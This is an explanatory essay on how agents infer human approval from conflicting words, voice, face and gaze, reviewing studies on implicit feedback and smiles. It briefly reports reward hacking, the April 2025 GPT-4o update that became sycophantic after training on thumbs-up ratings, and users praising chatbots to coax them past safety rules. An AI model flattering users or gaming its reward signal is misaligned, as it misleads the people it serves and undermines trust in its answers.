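# Inferring approval when a person's words, voice and face disagree

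## How an agent infers approval from what a person says and shows

Reward inference means estimating what a person values from evidence such as their statements, choices and reactions. Engineers need it to build artificial agents, such as chatbots and household robots, for people who have never written down everything they want. The evidence often arrives through several channels at once. A channel is a route by which a person's reaction reaches an observer: words, tone of voice, face, gaze or gesture. A channel conflict occurs when two channels, each read alone, suggest different answers about whether the person approves.

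Suppose a household robot with a camera and a microphone rearranges the kitchen while its owner is at work. It moves the mugs next to the kettle and clears the counter by putting the spice rack in a cupboard. The owner comes home, looks round and says "that's great, thanks" in a flat voice with a brief smile. The words are evidence of approval, the smile is weaker evidence of it, and the voice is evidence against it. The robot has to decide whether to leave the mugs where they are and whether to rearrange the bathroom too.

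### Rewards and the evidence for them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent improves by trial and error. A reward is a number that scores what happened, and a reward function is the rule that assigns the number. The agent looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total reward. The rule is short for chess, but for work in a kitchen it would have to cover reach, clutter, breakages, the teapot nobody may touch, and much that the owner has never put into words. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats it as normal for the true reward to be too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy, an approximation of it. According to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), even specialists commonly arrive at reward functions by trial and error and still run into reward hacking, where an agent scores well without doing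 what its designers wanted.

An agent can instead infer what people want from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning, which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces to papers from 1998 and 2000, recovers a reward function from the behaviour of someone who already does the task well. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, greatly broadened the range of evidence, arguing that people "leak" information about what they want when they push a robot aside or switch it off. Even a row of shoes by the front door is evidence, because somebody made the effort to line them up.

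Some of this evidence is explicit feedback, which the person means the agent to use, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a statement like "leave the mugs where they were". Implicit feedback is a reaction that the person does not intend as instruction. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) make this distinction by intention in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, and count facial expressions, tone of voice and gestures as implicit as long as nobody is using them to communicate. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, instead class spoken remarks as implicit, because a model must first translate a remark into a number, whereas a button press needs no interpretation. The distinction by intention is more useful when channels conflict, because an agent interpreting the owner's flat voice first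 needs to know whether the owner meant it as feedback.

Explicit approval is also scarce. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages that people sent to chatbots. About 82% contained no clear verdict on the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Developers therefore look at what users do. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company Cursor trains its coding model on users' responses to it. The measures they report include whether the model's edits remain in the user's code and whether the user follows up with a complaint.

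Even when people do give praise, they aren't always judging the response. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined requests that led to praise in one large set of chat logs and found that many came from users trying to get a model to break its safety rules. Those users praised the model to encourage it to continue.

### One update from one channel

Bayes' rule gives the size of the step from a signal to a belief. Let A stand for "the owner approves" and s for the signal. In odds form the rule is:

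P(A | s) / P(not A | s) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(s | A) / P(s | not A)]

The left side is the odds of approval after the signal, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is if the person approves than if they do not. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, even if the signal sounds warm.

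Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the owner has liked 60% of the assistant's past changes, so the starting odds of approval are 1.5. This owner is polite and says "that's great, thanks" after 90% of the changes they like and 60% of those they dislike. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so hearing those words raises the odds to 2.25 and the probability of approval from 60% to 69%. If a blunter owner said the same thing after 90% of liked changes but only 10% of disliked ones, the ratio would be 9 and the probability would rise to 93%. The assistant would learn more from the polite owner's silence than from their thanks. Silence follows 10% of liked changes and 40% of disliked ones, so the ratio is 0.25 and the probability drops to 27%.

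Those conditional probabilities are hard to get. Jeon and colleagues derive them from a model of choice. They treat any human behaviour as a pick from a set of options, and map each option to something the robot could do. The probability of picking an option is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Suppose the owner moves the mugs back when they could have left them. Suppose also that the new layout is worth one unit of reward more than the old one to an owner who approves, and one unit less to an owner who does not. The likelihood ratio for moving the mugs back is then exp(−β). With β at 1, the ratio is 0.37 and the probability of approval falls from 60% to 36%. With β at 3, the ratio is 0.05 and the probability falls from 60% to 7%.

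This works well for moving mugs, which changes the kitchen, but thanking somebody changes how they feel, or at least how the conversation goes. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the agent has to guess the set of options, it may guess wrong and infer a worse reward, and polite thanks looks like a clear case. The owner was choosing what to say to someone who had just spent an afternoon on their cupboards, not choosing between two kitchens, and "that's great, thanks" may be the best option even for an owner who hates the result. An agent that treats the remark as a choice of the new layout has a misspecified model, meaning that it relies on a wrong assumption about how a person's values produce the signals it observes.

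Either a person's words or their choices can mislead a system about what they want. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always picks cake. She may have mentioned the toast to impress her friends, or she may really want to eat better and pick cake in weak moments. A system that relies on her words and one that relies on her choices will reach conflicting conclusions, each with high confidence. At least one will be wrong, so simply multiplying the two likelihoods can produce nonsense.

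### Feeling, judgement and endorsement

So far "approves" has meant one thing, but it can mean at least three: a passing feeling, a judgment of how well something was done, or a later view of whether it was worth doing. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a useful injection and the patient winces in pain. A moment later the patient may judge that the nurse did the job well, and months later may be glad to have had the injection. The wince has a high likelihood ratio for "that hurt", a modest one for "the nurse was clumsy", and one close to 1 for "this was a mistake", because people wince at useful and pointless injections alike. An agent that treated winces as negative reward would therefore learn to stop giving injections, even useful ones.

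*Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses the term reflective endorsement for the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when they assess it from their later preferences. They may come to regret something that pleases them now, or to approve of something that requires a sacrifice now.

There is some evidence of how much people's first judgements differ from their later ones. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate their chatbot conversations straight away and again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Across the 71 conversations with both ratings, trust changed in 40 and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy, then heard from a colleague that the policy no longer existed. The sample is tiny, and trust was the only one of five measures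 to change significantly (p = 0.045), a result that would not remain significant after correcting for five tests. A fall in trust is plausible, but the study can't reliably show how large it is.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classified over 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline when the assistant risked distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Ratings fell well below the baseline when the transcript showed that a user had already acted against their own values, often with regret. But users who had taken on false beliefs still rated above the baseline, presumably because they had not noticed. People rate an interaction based on what they know at the time. The data cannot show how the same users would have rated a better answer, so they do not prove that people prefer the harmful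 one.

Treating ratings as endorsement has already caused problems for developers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became markedly sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company attributes the shift to several changes in combination, and says user feedback likely amplified it because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

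In the kitchen, the owner may be tired, think the new layout is sensible, and still open the wrong cupboard three weeks later. The owner's voice is mostly evidence of tiredness, so the decision about the bathroom depends mostly on whether the owner still opens the wrong cupboard.

### Where channel conflicts come from

Six different causes could lie behind the owner's reaction.

| Source of conflict | What happened in the kitchen | What the assistant can infer |
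|---|---|---|
| Polite display | The owner thanks and smiles at anyone who does a chore | Very little from the words or the smile |
| Masking | The owner dislikes the layout and acts pleased to hide it | Little from the words; a slip in the voice counts against approval |
| Sarcasm | The owner means the opposite and uses the flat voice to show it | Disapproval, openly expressed |
| Mixed feelings | The owner likes the clear counter and misses the spice rack | Approval of one change and not the other |
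| Reaction to something else | The owner had a bad day at work | Nothing about the kitchen from the voice |
| Sensor error | The owner sounded normal and the software misread the recording | Nothing from the voice until a better reading |

Polite display and masking both make kind words weaker evidence of approval. A polite display follows a social convention, so a person produces it whether or not they approve, and the likelihood ratio is near 1. Masking happens only when a person disapproves, so it makes kind words more common among displeased people and raises the ratio's denominator.

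People may be polite to an assistant even though it is a machine. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), software detected a happy expression at the start of 21 conversations with a robot and 22 with a human partner. The study interprets this as a sign that people accepted the robot as a conversation partner. That may be right, but a smile at the start of a conversation can't show what the person thought of the rest of it.

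When a person has mixed feelings, their words and voice are both accurate. The agent errs by asking a yes-or-no question about a change with several parts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features, and in the kitchen one weight would be for clear counters and another for having the spices within reach. The words can then be evidence about the first weight and the voice about the second.

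An agent can't easily tell whether a person is reacting to it or to something else. Cui and colleagues point out that people react late or in anticipation, and that a room usually contains more than the agent. They add that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, so an agent that knows what prompted a smile must still work out what it means. The software that reads faces also makes mistakes. When the researchers in the healthcare study reviewed their video, they found that people whose faces had been labeled "Sad" or "Disgust" were often concentrating on a question. An owner trying to work out where the colander is could well get the same label.

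Sarcasm and masking can produce identical recordings of pleased words in a flat voice. A sarcastic speaker needs the listener to notice the mismatch, and so has a reason to exaggerate the flatness. A masking speaker needs the listener to take the words at face value, and so tries to remove the flatness and, with enough skill, leaves no mismatch. Warm words in a warm voice are therefore strong evidence against sarcasm but almost no evidence against skilled masking.

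The strength of the inference also depends on the alternative to approval. Suppose that among owners who say "that's great, thanks", those who approve sound flat one time in ten, those who are being sarcastic nine times in ten, and those who are masking two times in ten. A flat voice then divides the odds of approval by nine if the only alternative is sarcasm, but by two if the only alternative is masking. An assistant that has never heard its owner be sarcastic should therefore infer much less from a flat voice than one that hears sarcasm from its owner every morning.

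The assistant should also reply differently to sarcasm than to masking. A sarcastic owner has complained and expects an answer, so the assistant can offer to put the mugs back. If the owner is masking displeasure, they have decided not to complain, and the assistant would disregard that decision by saying it can hear displeasure. It would do better to ask an ordinary question, such as which cupboard the owner would open first for a mug.

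## What agents have learned from faces, gaze and other reactions

Measuring how approval shows in a face requires recordings of people reacting to an agent. It also requires ground truth, meaning a record of the right answer that doesn't come from the reactions themselves. Researchers have used money, keypresses, stated preferences and logs of a robot's mistakes. The choice matters most when a person's words, voice and face disagree. If a study treats the words as the truth, a system that reads a sincere frown behind a polite remark as disapproval is scored as wrong.

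### Watching a taxi for money

To build EMPATHIC, their framework for learning from implicit feedback, Cui and colleagues had 17 people, mostly computer science students, watch a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Observers started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 a session to lease the taxi, and gained or lost chips according to its score. The researchers therefore knew which events were good or bad for the observers without relying on their faces. They told the observers only that they were recording reactions for research, so the observers had little reason to perform for the taxi. They also made the taxi drive badly by having it choose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, which gave people plenty to react to.

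Software measured each observer's head movements and facial muscle activity. From these measurements, a neural network learned to predict which of the three rewards the taxi had just received. The network's input didn't include the taxi or the grid, so its mapping from faces to rewards could, in principle, be used for another task.

An agent can then use the network to infer what an observer wants. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three kinds of object. Suppose the taxi hits a roadblock and, from the observer's face, the network gives a probability of 50% to +6, 20% to −1 and 30% to −5 (the numbers are invented). The agent multiplies the probability of each of the two assignments that make roadblocks worth +6 by 0.5, each of the two that make them worth −1 by 0.2, and each of the two that make them worth −5 by 0.3. It repeats this at every event and acts on the most probable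 assignment.

The observers' faces contained a little information about the rewards. Six of the researchers first tried to infer the rewards themselves by watching the faces alongside a version of the game that disguised the objects. They scored their guesses with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, −1 when they disagree on every pair, and 0 on average for random guesses. Their mean score was 0.21, equivalent to ordering about 60% of pairs correctly. The best score was 0.57, or about 78% of pairs, and one researcher did worse than chance. The trained network beat chance on episodes it had not seen (p = 0.0024), but those episodes came from the same 17 people as its training data.

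A live test used ten new people. The pandemic prevented normal experiments, so the researchers recruited friends, tested them at home, and did not pay them or let them practise driving the taxi. The agent updated its beliefs from their reactions during a single episode. In nine of the ten sessions it earned more than a random policy would, and in seven it ended up giving the highest probability to rewards that lead to the best behaviour. The results are encouraging for such a rough trial, but it was too small to show how often the method would fail with strangers.

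For the transfer test, 14 of the original observers watched a robot arm sort cans into a recycling bin. The researchers averaged the network's reading of how positive each face looked and ranked eight robot movements by that average. The ranking correlated with the true scores (tau = 0.70, p = 0.034). This is the most impressive figure in the study, but it comes from pooling many people's faces for each movement, and a household robot usually has only one or two people to watch.

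The most important finding for conflicting channels, reported in an appendix, is that smiles did not correlate strongly with either good or bad events in the game. Two of the researchers marked every smile, pout, frown, raised eyebrow, nod, head shake and eye-roll in the recordings without seeing the game, and smiles made up a large share of these gestures. In Bayes' rule, a smile in this experiment had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods to follow good ones, most often after about a second and a half. Several earlier systems treated every smile as positive feedback, so they would have rewarded the taxi in this experiment for many of its crashes.

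The observers smiled at crashes even though they were losing money, which makes this result hard to dismiss. Still, the sums were small and a taxi that steers into parked cars is funny, so people might smile less at a robot that breaks their dishes. Cui and colleagues say the result could be specific to their setting, though it fits other research on smiles, including smiles of frustration.

The faces also showed whether something was bad more reliably than how bad it was. Reactions to losing 1 point and losing 5 followed very similar patterns. Of the six starting beliefs the researchers gave the agent, the hardest to correct was a 90% belief in a ranking that swapped these two penalties. A household robot with the same limitation could learn that its owner dislikes both a misplaced mug and a broken teapot without learning which is worse.

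### Asking people to teach with their faces and voices

Most earlier work asked people to teach the agent, but EMPATHIC's observers weren't trying to teach. In *Face valuing* (2016), an agent used a person's explicit corrections to learn what that person's expressions meant, and then needed fewer corrections. It also learned to wait for an affirmative expression before moving towards an object. This is useful when the person deliberately signals with their face, but risky if they smile at everything.

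Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger experiment at a science museum in Amsterdam. They asked 561 visitors, aged 6 to 72, to train a character in a version of Super Mario Bros by pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The character learned through TAMER, a method that models a person's live feedback and picks the actions it predicts the person will reward. The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train the character, though only the keypresses did. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard comparing them with the family or friends training alongside them.

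Afterwards, the researchers trained a network to tell positive from negative keypresses using two seconds of video around each one. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

| What the visitors experienced | Accuracy of reading the keypress from the face |
|---|---|
| Keys only | 66% |
| Told their faces would count | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Told their faces would count, with leaderboard | 78% |

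People who believed they were teaching with their faces exaggerated their expressions, particularly around the mouth, and became easier to read. The leaderboard helped more than the instruction to use facial expressions, which suggests that people's faces are more informative when they care about the result, even if nobody has asked them for expressions.

These figures make the method look better than it would be in use, because the network was given only moments when a visitor had already decided to press a key. A working agent would also have to recognise when a person isn't reacting to it. Li and colleagues tested learning from faces only in simulation, by replaying the recorded sessions with the network's guesses in place of the keypresses. In three of the four groups, the character did little better than with random feedback. In the group with 78% accuracy, it scored around 10 points,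 compared with around 20 for perfect guesses, in a game where finishing a level earns 100.

Using keypresses as ground truth also hides any conflict between a visitor's face and their keypress. If a visitor smiled while pressing the key for bad behaviour, and the network classified the smile as approval, the study counted an error. The error rate was 34% among visitors who used only keys. Some of those errors must be misread faces, but others may be expressions that did conflict with the keypress, and the accuracy figures can't separate the two.

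Voices raise the same difficulty. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), Knierim, Jain and colleagues studied prosody (the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech). Fourteen people guided an agent around a grid using only "yes" and "no". The researchers told them the agent would hear how they spoke, and asked them to talk as if to a two-year-old. Another participant, who didn't know the task, was actually steering the agent.

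Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "no" more loudly than "yes". But loudness correlated significantly with the quality of the move for only three teachers, one correlation went in the opposite direction, and there was no significant relationship across the group (p = 0.23). Adding prosody improved learning for three of the four teachers whose data the researchers used to train an agent. An agent may therefore benefit from learning how one teacher uses tone, but it can't assume that the next teacher uses it the same way.

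Knierim and colleagues gave "yes" a value of 1 and "no" a value of −1, then multiplied that value by the loudness, energy or pitch of the voice. Tone could change how much a word counted but not whether it counted as approval or disapproval. The analysis therefore could not have detected sarcasm, and it would have scored a furious "yes" as stronger approval than a calm one.

Brain signals might avoid some of these problems, because people don't produce them for an audience. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used decoded brain responses to train a simulated robot arm to move objects around obstacles. The arm did about as well as one trained on a detailed hand-designed reward. However, few people will want to wear the recording equipment while a robot does their housework.

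### Reading people who are reading a screen

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and webcam-estimated gaze of paid online workers as they questioned chatbots. In 695 side-by-side comparisons, the workers said which of two answers they preferred, and the study used these stated preferences as the ground truth. The workers consented to the recording and calibrated the eye tracker themselves, so "secretly" in the title describes a possible use rather than this experiment.

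A model given only the text of the two answers predicted the preference 55% of the time, while one that used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. Part of that gain may be an artefact of how Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements. They used all their data, including the comparisons on which they then tested the model, and this tends to inflate accuracy. With every measurement left in, accuracy was 61%, which is the safer figure.

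Mouse data mattered more than gaze data. Removing the mouse data cut accuracy to 61%, while removing the gaze data cut it to 63%. Readers have to scroll through a long answer, so the mouse data show how far they got, and people tended to read further into answers they liked. The difference was larger when the researchers used the predictions to train eight small language models. On a ten-point scale, training on predictions from text raised the quality of answers by 0.12, training on predictions with mouse data but no gaze data raised it by 0.35, and adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19. Another language model did most of the scoring.

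Reading time differs from a smile as evidence because it shows attention, which people can give to an answer because it's good, confusing or wrong in an interesting way. An agent could also increase reading time by putting the useful part last. But few people scroll to be polite, so scrolling might be useful evidence when someone's praise is in doubt.

*Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) changes a chatbot's answer while the person is still reading it. It estimates seven basic emotions from webcam images and converts them into four states: engaged, confused, frustrated and bored. It updates its estimate of the user's state as new images arrive, but waits for persistent evidence before acting, so that a blink doesn't trigger a change. It can then switch at the end of a sentence to simpler language, an example, an analogy, a summary or a more sympathetic tone.

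Twenty people who had been briefed on the camera used Aura and two ordinary chatbots to learn the difference between easily confused concepts. They spent an average of 73 seconds on each interaction with Aura, 93 with GPT-4o and 100 with Llama-3, the model Aura runs on. Quiz scores were almost the same for all three, at 89% to 90%. Eleven of the 20 people ranked Aura first.

The time saving is useful if it holds up, but the experiment doesn't show that reading faces produced it. Four of Aura's five interventions make an explanation easier or shorter, and the fifth offers sympathy. Any of them might have helped regardless of what the person's face showed. A fairer comparison would be with a version of Aura that switches style at random, or in response to somebody else's face. Schuchert and Holz also trained the part that chooses interventions on conversations generated by a language model,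 rather than on examples of real people being confused.

Other recent tests give reason to doubt the face-reading step. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) compared automatic analyses of users' language and faces with what the users felt. The language analysis was right 45% of the time and the face analysis about 24%. The face software often mislabelled concentration as anger or disgust, while the language software labelled people unhappy because they were telling a sad story about the past. *UUBench* (2026) scored nine conversational video systems on how well their replies met needs that users conveyed by face, gaze, head movement and gesture. All nine averaged below zero on each of these cues, but eight averaged above zero on responding to the purpose of what the user said.

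### Reactions to a robot's mistakes

Reactions have proved most practical for detecting that something has gone wrong, which is easier than estimating how much a person values each outcome. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016) reported smiles and nods when a robot behaved correctly and frowns and averted eyes when it didn't, but it also reported incongruent behaviour that made the two cases harder to tell apart.

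Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a robot arm that deals with this ambiguity by asking the user. It watches the user's face and listens for remarks that hint at a mistake. If it notices a possible sign of one while moving or within three seconds of moving, it pauses and asks a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" Users can also report a mistake at any time.

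In a study with 28 people, half used this robot and half used one that relied entirely on their reports. The robot that watched for reactions detected mistakes sooner, after 9.0 seconds against 11.2 in an assembly task and 4.8 against 6.7 in a packing task. It detected every mistake that its users noticed. In the assembly task, it detected 39% of these from reactions and 61% from users' reports. In the packing task, it detected 54% from reactions. One participant said they felt uncomfortable telling the robot it had done something wrong and were relieved when it detected the mistake by itself.

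That participant's discomfort points to a weakness in the design. When a user answers that all is well, the robot temporarily requires stronger facial evidence before it asks again. This makes sense if the facial signal was a false alarm, but if the user was just being polite, the robot becomes less sensitive to the face, the only channel that had shown the problem.

Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) then tested the idea outside the laboratory in *Signal or 'Noise'*. They left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for three weeks, with signs and a taped line to warn people about the cameras, and recorded 49 people who agreed to take part. People visibly reacted to all but one of the robot's 43 mistakes, but they also reacted to their friends, phones and passers-by.

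People smiled during 60% of the mistakes and, outside the mistakes, in 62% of interactions. These percentages can't be compared directly because a first reaction to a mistake lasted about nine seconds on average, while a whole interaction lasted more than five minutes. Someone has many more chances to smile in five minutes than in nine seconds, so people may well have smiled more often per second while the robot was failing. The similar percentages therefore don't show that a smile is uninformative, and at this coffee machine it could even have been weak evidence of a mistake.

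The same imbalance makes other reactions more informative. People grimaced at 21% of the mistakes, froze at 14% and stepped in to help the robot at 44%, and the researchers saw none of these reactions at any other time. Reaching over to move a cup takes effort, much like moving the mugs back, and is less likely than a smile to be mere politeness.

People's reactions can also fade over time. In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) recorded 72 people playing a video game with a robot and 40 people being photographed by one. Participants' faces were less active later in both kinds of session. The decline was slight in the photography sessions, and the robot changed its behaviour between rounds of the game, so familiarity is only one possible cause. If familiarity is the cause, a blank face after a month with a robot is weaker evidence of indifference than a blank face on the first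 day.

Few groups have produced working detectors on shared data. Nine teams registered for the *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025), a competition to detect robot failures in conversation, and two submitted models. The *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026) added the task of anticipating failures, and three of nine teams submitted valid models. All five entries beat the organisers' baseline on at least one task.

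### Whether anyone tested a conflict

Several of these studies recorded more than one channel, but none of those in the table was designed to find out which channel was right when two disagreed.

| Study | Ground truth | What people knew | Treatment of conflicting channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Points that decided their pay | Recorded "for research purposes" | Used only face and head movements |
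| Li and colleagues | Keypresses | Some believed their faces would train the agent | Counted a mismatch as an error |
| Knierim and colleagues | Quality of the agent's move | Told the agent heard their tone | Let tone strengthen a word but not reverse it |
| Candon and colleagues | Users' ratings of the robot | Consented to video | Recorded faces and ratings, but analysed change over time |
| Stiber and colleagues, laboratory | Mistakes that users noticed | Consented to the study | Asked the user and accepted the answer |
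| Stiber and colleagues, coffee robot | Mistakes visible on video | Signs and written consent | Counted each kind of reaction separately |
| Chang and colleagues | Stated preference | Consented and calibrated the tracker | Combined mouse and gaze to predict the statement |
| Schuchert and Holz | None for the user's state; quizzes and ratings for the outcome | Briefed on the sensing | Used only the face |

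Testing how to infer approval when words, voice and face disagree requires ground truth that comes from none of them, and people who have a reason to hide what they feel. The payments in the taxi experiment provided the ground truth, but the observers had nobody to be polite to. An experimenter could keep the poker chips and ask each observer to tell the taxi's designer, in person, how the taxi had done. The chips would show which runs had cost the observer money, and the recordings would show whether words, voice or face best distinguished those runs from the profitable ones.

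## Smiles that do not mean approval

The crashing taxis that people smiled at in the EMPATHIC experiment were slightly comic. A broken web form is less funny, but *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) found that nearly everyone who struggled with one smiled.

### A form built to fail

The 27 participants were graduate students at MIT who thought they were testing how easy the form was to use. Each sat alone in a room with a camera while a synthetic voice read the screens aloud. The form displayed a claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished within two minutes, a figure the researchers had invented, and a large timer ran in the middle of the screen. The form rejected the date for being in the wrong format, though it had not specified one. It then rejected the "About Me" section for being shorter than 500 characters.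 Next, it showed nearly illegible CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and rejected every answer. Finally, the students were asked to look at the camera and explain why they had been slower than most people.

The students then watched a video of a laughing baby and told the camera a funny story, so the researchers also had recordings of them in a better mood. Afterwards the students rated how frustrated and how delighted they had felt. The frustration seems to have been real, since two students said it had left them unwilling to share a happy memory.

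The researchers dropped the recordings of three students who guessed that the form was rigged, which left 24 recordings of frustrated people explaining themselves. About 90% of these people smiled. Almost everyone also smiled when delighted, so the likelihood ratio of a smile for delight over frustration was close to 1.

In a separate experiment, 15 employees of a large company described a frustrating memory and a delightful one to a cartoon face on a screen, and the researchers encouraged them to show the emotion. About 90% did not smile while acting frustrated. Even if MIT students smile more than company employees, that could hardly account for the gap between 90% of the students smiling and 10% of the employees.

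Hoque and colleagues averaged measurements of the face and voice over each clip, then trained five standard classifiers to sort the clips into frustrated, delighted and neutral. The best was right 88% of the time on acted clips and 48% on natural ones. The five averaged 82% and 42%. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 38% on the natural clips, because 27 of the 72 were neutral, so the typical classifier did only slightly better than that.

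This matters because much of what researchers know about faces comes from posed expressions. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, found that two-thirds of the face perception studies published between 2000 and 2020 used four collections of mostly posed photographs. A system trained to recognize frustration from Hoque's actors would treat a smile as strong evidence against it, and would have classified most of the students as content with the form.

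The researchers suggest that the students smiled out of politeness or to help themselves cope. They stress that the students were alone, but these smiles come from recordings in which the students were speaking to a camera and knew that somebody would watch.

### Telling frustrated smiles from delighted ones

The timing of a smile might still help even if its presence is uninformative. For a second analysis, Hoque and colleagues used silent footage of the students filling in the form or watching the baby video. Many students had moved out of the camera's view, which left 20 smiles from the form and 14 from the baby video.

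Software scored the strength of the smile in each frame from 0 to 100. The researchers cut each clip into one-second pieces and measured four things in each: the smile's average strength, its peak relative to the whole clip's peak, how fast it was growing or fading, and how many frames were above the clip's average. Delighted smiles were stronger on average (76 against 47) and longer (13.8 seconds against 7.5), and some built up gradually. The best classifier separated the two kinds of smile with a reported accuracy of 92%, while ten people who watched the same clips averaged about 69%.

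The 92% is hard to interpret. The published figure, 92.3%, doesn't correspond to any whole number of the 34 clips, since 31 correct answers would be 91.2% and 32 would be 94.1%. The other three classifiers' scores do correspond to whole numbers. If 31 is right, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 97%. Even that interval is too narrow, because at most 27 students supplied the clips, so some came from the same person. The researchers tested each clip on a classifier trained on all the others, which could include another smile from the same person. They acknowledge that this kind of test can give optimistic results.

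The classifier may also have learned something other than the difference between frustration and delight. Every frustrated smile came from someone filling in a form and every delighted one from someone watching a video, so signs of typing or watching would have been enough to separate them. The best classifier could also have used the length of each clip, because it padded short clips with zeros, and a long video of a laughing baby gives people more time to smile than an error message does. Smiles had different timing in these two situations, which is a good reason to test timing elsewhere, but the experiment can't show that the same pattern would identify a displeased owner in a kitchen.

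The abstract's claim that people were "below chance" at recognising frustrated smiles is also misleading. The paper gives the human raters' accuracy on these smiles as 51% in its table, 54% in the main text and 53% in the conclusion. Hoque and colleagues set chance at 59%, because 20 of the 34 clips showed frustration. But random guessing would identify 59% of the frustrated smiles only if the guesser called 59% of all the clips frustrated. The raters called only about 38% of the clips frustrated, and random guessing at that rate would have identified about 38% of the frustrated smiles.

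The raters did better than chance, but were strongly biased towards seeing smiles as happy. They recognised more than 80% of the delighted smiles, but also called nearly half of the frustrated ones delighted. A rater's judgement that a smile was delighted had a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, so it was weak evidence of delight.

Other work on timing tries to separate posed smiles from spontaneous ones. *Distinguishing Posed and Spontaneous Smiles by Facial Dynamics* (2017) cites an accuracy of 87% for this task, and *HadaSmileNet* (2025) is also meant to recognise genuine smiles. But the frustrated students smiled without being asked to, so a perfect detector of posed smiles would have classified all their smiles as spontaneous. A designer who took "spontaneous" to mean "pleased" would then have wrongly concluded that the students were pleased.

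### Whether smiling eyes prove enjoyment

The best-known test of a sincere smile is whether it involves the eyes. Every smile uses the muscle that pulls the corners of the mouth towards the ears. In a Duchenne smile, the muscle around the eyes also contracts, lifting the cheeks and wrinkling the skin at the outer corners of the eyes. This smile is named after Duchenne de Boulogne, who described it in 1862 after stimulating facial muscles with electricity.

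The psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues argued that the Duchenne smile reveals genuine enjoyment. Anyone can move their mouth at will, but Ekman's group estimated that 80% of people cannot deliberately contract the eye muscle, according to Krumhuber's thesis on smiles. Early results supported them. *The Duchenne smile* (Ekman, Davidson and Friesen, 1990) recorded people watching films alone and found more Duchenne smiles during pleasant films than unpleasant ones. Duchenne smiles also correlated with reports of positive feeling, while other smiles did not. Frank, Ekman and Friesen (1993) list similar findings in other settings, including more Duchenne smiles from depressed patients at discharge interviews than at admission.

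An agent that has already seen a smile needs to know how much more often smiles involve the eyes when people are enjoying themselves than when they aren't. Three experiments give a rough idea.

Krumhuber and Manstead (2009), in *Can Duchenne smiles be feigned?*, compared natural smiles with posed ones. According to Krumhuber's thesis, thirty-two students watched jokes, a cartoon and funny clips, then looked at pictures of dull objects while trying to smile as if amused, with £10 for the most convincing performance. The smiles involved the eyes in 70% of the natural cases and 83% of the posed ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the prize probably encouraged big smiles. Still, the students had little trouble producing an expression that most people supposedly couldn't fake, and they reported much less positive feeling while posing.

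The second experiment was closer to everyday politeness. Jarrett (2012), in *Most people can fake a genuine "Duchenne" smile*, reports that Sarah Gunnery and colleagues asked 96 students to act out real pleasure, such as getting a good exam grade, and pretended pleasure, such as receiving a present they didn't like. The students used their eyes in 31% of the smiles for real pleasure and 24% of those for pretended pleasure. When the researchers showed them a photograph of a Duchenne smile, 71% could copy it. All of these smiles were acted, so the experiment can't show what people do when a present really disappoints them.

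The third used spontaneous smiles. Jeffrey Girard and colleagues recorded 136 volunteers during tasks meant to produce amusement, embarrassment, fear or pain. Spice (2021) reports in *"Smiling Eyes" Likely Don't Signify True Happiness After All* that 90% of the smiles that came with positive emotion were Duchenne smiles, but so were 80% of those that came without it.

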